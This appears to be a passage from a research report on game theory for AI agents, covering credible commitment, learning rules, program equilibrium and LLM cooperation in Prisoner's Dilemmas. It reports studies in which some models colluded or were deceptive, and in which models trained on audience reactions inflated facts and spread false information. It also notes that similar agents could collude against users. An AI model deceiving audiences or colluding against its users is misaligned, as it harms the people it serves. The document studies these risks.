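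Suppose a monopolist earns 10 if nobody enters, 4 if it accommodates a rival and 1 if it fights. It uses an AI agent to set prices, and the agent's objective gives market share enough weight that it fights any entrant. A rival stays out if it learns this before deciding, which happens with probability p, and otherwise enters. The monopolist therefore earns 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p on average. If p is above one third, this is more than the 4 it would earn by accommodating. If p is below one third, the monopolist would do better with an agent that maximizes only profit.

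The best distortion depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyse owners who write pay contracts for their managers. When firms compete by choosing quantities, owners reward production beyond its effect on profit, and both firms can end up poorer, as in the earlier duopoly. When firms sell slightly different goods and compete on price, owners give managers a marginal reward smaller than the marginal profit.

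In an example calculated for this report, each firm's sales are 30 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and there are no production costs. If both firms' agents maximise profit, each charges 10 and each firm earns 200. If owners can instead visibly instruct their agents to act as if each unit cost something to produce, each owner's best instruction, given the other's, is a cost of about 1.36. Both agents then charge about 10.9 and each firm earns about 208, so customers pay more even though the firms have made no agreement.

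Business users could do the same by choosing among AI agents, but rivals would need to know more than which model a firm uses. The firm may have given the model private instructions, and may replace or overrule the agent if a threat fails. An owner who keeps full control of an agent can't use it to make a credible commitment.

Developers have different incentives from the firms that use their agents. A developer that supplied both firms and took a share of their profits would gain most from agents that maximised the firms' joint profit. In the quantity duopoly, such agents would produce less than ordinary competitors, and buyers would pay more. Competition between developers might weaken this incentive, but a firm would have little reason to leave a developer whose agents kept its profits high.

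### Selfish learning in repeated games

As in the duopoly, unusual goals can benefit an agent even when hidden, if others have time to learn from its behavior. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of learners who play the same game many times. In its main example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A player's strategy gives its probability of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round.

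A selfish learner occasionally considers a slightly different strategy and adopts it if it raises the learner's own payoff. When two selfish learners played each other, only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

McAvoy and colleagues compare selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. When the players' payoffs are close, a team learner adopts strategy changes that raise their total. When the payoffs are far apart, it adopts changes that narrow the gap. Replacing one of two selfish learners with a team learner led most pairs to cooperate. When both players start by defecting, the team learner begins to cooperate occasionally. By making this cooperation depend on what the other player does, it can reach a strategy that makes cooperating more rewarding for the selfish learner, which then starts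 to cooperate.

The team learner gives up some payoff at first, so which rule spreads depends on how long a pair has to learn. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning takes over. With somewhat more steps, the outcome depends on how common each rule is at the start. With more than about 60, team learning spreads even if few agents use it at first. A company that compared AI negotiators after a short trial could therefore pick the selfish ones, even if the others would have earned more in a long business relationship.

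Selfish learning can persist in games where two selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome. In one such game, the best result requires the players to do different things, and selfish learners settle into a pattern where one player always gets the better role. This is unfair, but selection responds only to the average payoff. McAvoy and colleagues also tested learners that valued only fairness or only the total payoff. Neither did as well as team learning against a selfish learner, because the first got stuck at low payoffs and the second was easy to exploit. They didn't test every rule, so some other rule might displace team learning.

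People also seem to care about fairness when they learn, but less when they know they are facing a machine. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program. Always cooperating would have earned them the most in every condition. Against a generous program, cooperation rose from 31 to 85 per cent, but against a program designed to take the larger share, it ended at 33 per cent. When experimenters told people beforehand that their opponent was a computer, this difference disappeared. An AI agent that seeks the larger share might therefore do better against people who know it is an AI.

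### What others can see of an AI's decision rule

Whether someone can use an AI agent to make a credible commitment depends on what others can find out about the agent. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Caspar Oesterheld argues that credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI than for people, because developers can give an AI any goals and change its source code. Oesterheld also expects real cases to be less clear-cut than models in which agents read each other's code. Human organisations are already partly transparent, since outsiders can read a legislature's rules and ask its members how they will vote.

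A developer could publish a policy that describes how its agents bargain. This helps only if others can check that the agents follow it, because Samuelson's objection about mimics applies to policies as well as faces. An agent's past behaviour is harder to fake. Because copies of a model are nearly identical, a rival can learn from how any of them behaved, or buy access and test one privately. But past behaviour becomes a less useful guide when the developer updates the model or the user changes its instructions.

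Readable code is the most direct evidence of what an agent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) sets out the formal model, in which players submit programs that can inspect each other before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. For example, suppose a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might earn 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and the cooperator earns 1. Two copies of the program then earn 7 each, and any other program earns at most 4 against it, so the two copies are a program equilibrium. A player can't exploit the program by copying its code, because the copy would cooperate too.

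This mutual cooperation doesn't require repeated play or unusual preferences. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. More generally, programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Herold and Kuzmics found a similar range of outcomes when preferences were visible and could depend on the opponent's type.

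If programs cooperate only with identical code, even a trivial difference ends cooperation. A program could instead look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, but this is difficult in practice. A neural network's decisions are also much harder to work out from its parameters than a short program's are from its code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. Their interpretations could be wrong, so Pardo's result about unreliable signals is also relevant.

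In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive. A player who can read an opponent's code may still not understand what it does.

### Agents told that they are similar

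Agents with unreadable code might still learn how similar they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers told each model that it was 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent similar to the other player, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

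| Model | Response to a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Always defected at 0 per cent; reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated most often (70 per cent of the time) at a score of 80 per cent, but never at 100 |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Defected at every level |
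| **GPT-4o** | Mixed both acts at every level, with a slow rise in cooperation |

Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. Most often they assumed that it would otherwise defect, and occasionally that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is better when that probability is above 50 per cent under the first assumption and above 75 per cent under the second, which may help explain why models switched at different points.

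Kundu and colleagues build a formal model in which an agent that considers changing its strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability b. For two players, this gives the same formula as for *homo moralis* and a selfish EDT agent, with b in place of κ or σ. In the dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above one half. Full cooperation is harder to sustain with more players, and the models did cooperate less in a game with several players.

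The models' written reasoning suggests, though not conclusively, that they cooperated out of selfish evidential reasoning more than altruism. An automated judge found that they regularly appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the total. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar reasoners will choose alike, and this argument appeared in up to 96 per cent of answers. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. Kimi K2.6, which cooperated at high scores here, moved towards CDT when researchers trained it against its twin.

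The source of the score made much less difference to the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score was based on one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, science questions, dice rolls and coin tosses. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score reflected only random noise. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

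Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores from how often the models' answers agreed. The models were very similar on moral and personality questions but not on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions. They achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation when they were given the moral and personality scores before playing, but almost none when they were given the exam scores. When the models instead judged each other's similarity from their exam answers and reasoning, they saw far more similarity and achieved 62 per cent of the gain.

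Models that act on these judgments can be exploited. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score, although its answers on the moral and personality tests were similar to those of the other models, so it could exploit any model that took the score as a reason to cooperate. If users chose agents by their winnings, its rule would displace the others' until they stopped trusting such scores. A score based on how agents had behaved in similar dilemmas would be harder to exploit, provided they behaved the same way when they knew they were being measured. But similar agents could also use reliable scores to collude against their users or other people.

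### Competing for customers and audiences

An AI agent can also gain by persuading people, who usually can't see its code or its reasons. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used audience reactions to train language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models sold more, won more votes and attracted more engagement. They also began to contradict product descriptions, use more inflammatory political language and spread false information, for example by inflating the death toll in a news story.

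Deception spread because deceptive messages did better with the audience, although nobody rewarded deception directly. Flattery can spread in the same way when it happens to accompany correct answers. Suppose a tenth of sales pitches misrepresent the product, and these succeed 30 per cent of the time while honest ones succeed 20 per cent of the time. If the number of each kind of pitch grows in proportion to its success rate, 14 per cent of pitches are misleading after one round and about 87 per cent after ten.

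The outcome could change if customers remember how sellers treated them. If every satisfied buyer made two more purchases and no misled buyer returned, an honest pitch would bring in 0.6 sales on average and a misleading one 0.3. But a developer that trained its model only on first sales would still reward misleading pitches. Competition would therefore favour honesty only if later purchases also affected training or led users to switch to a different agent.
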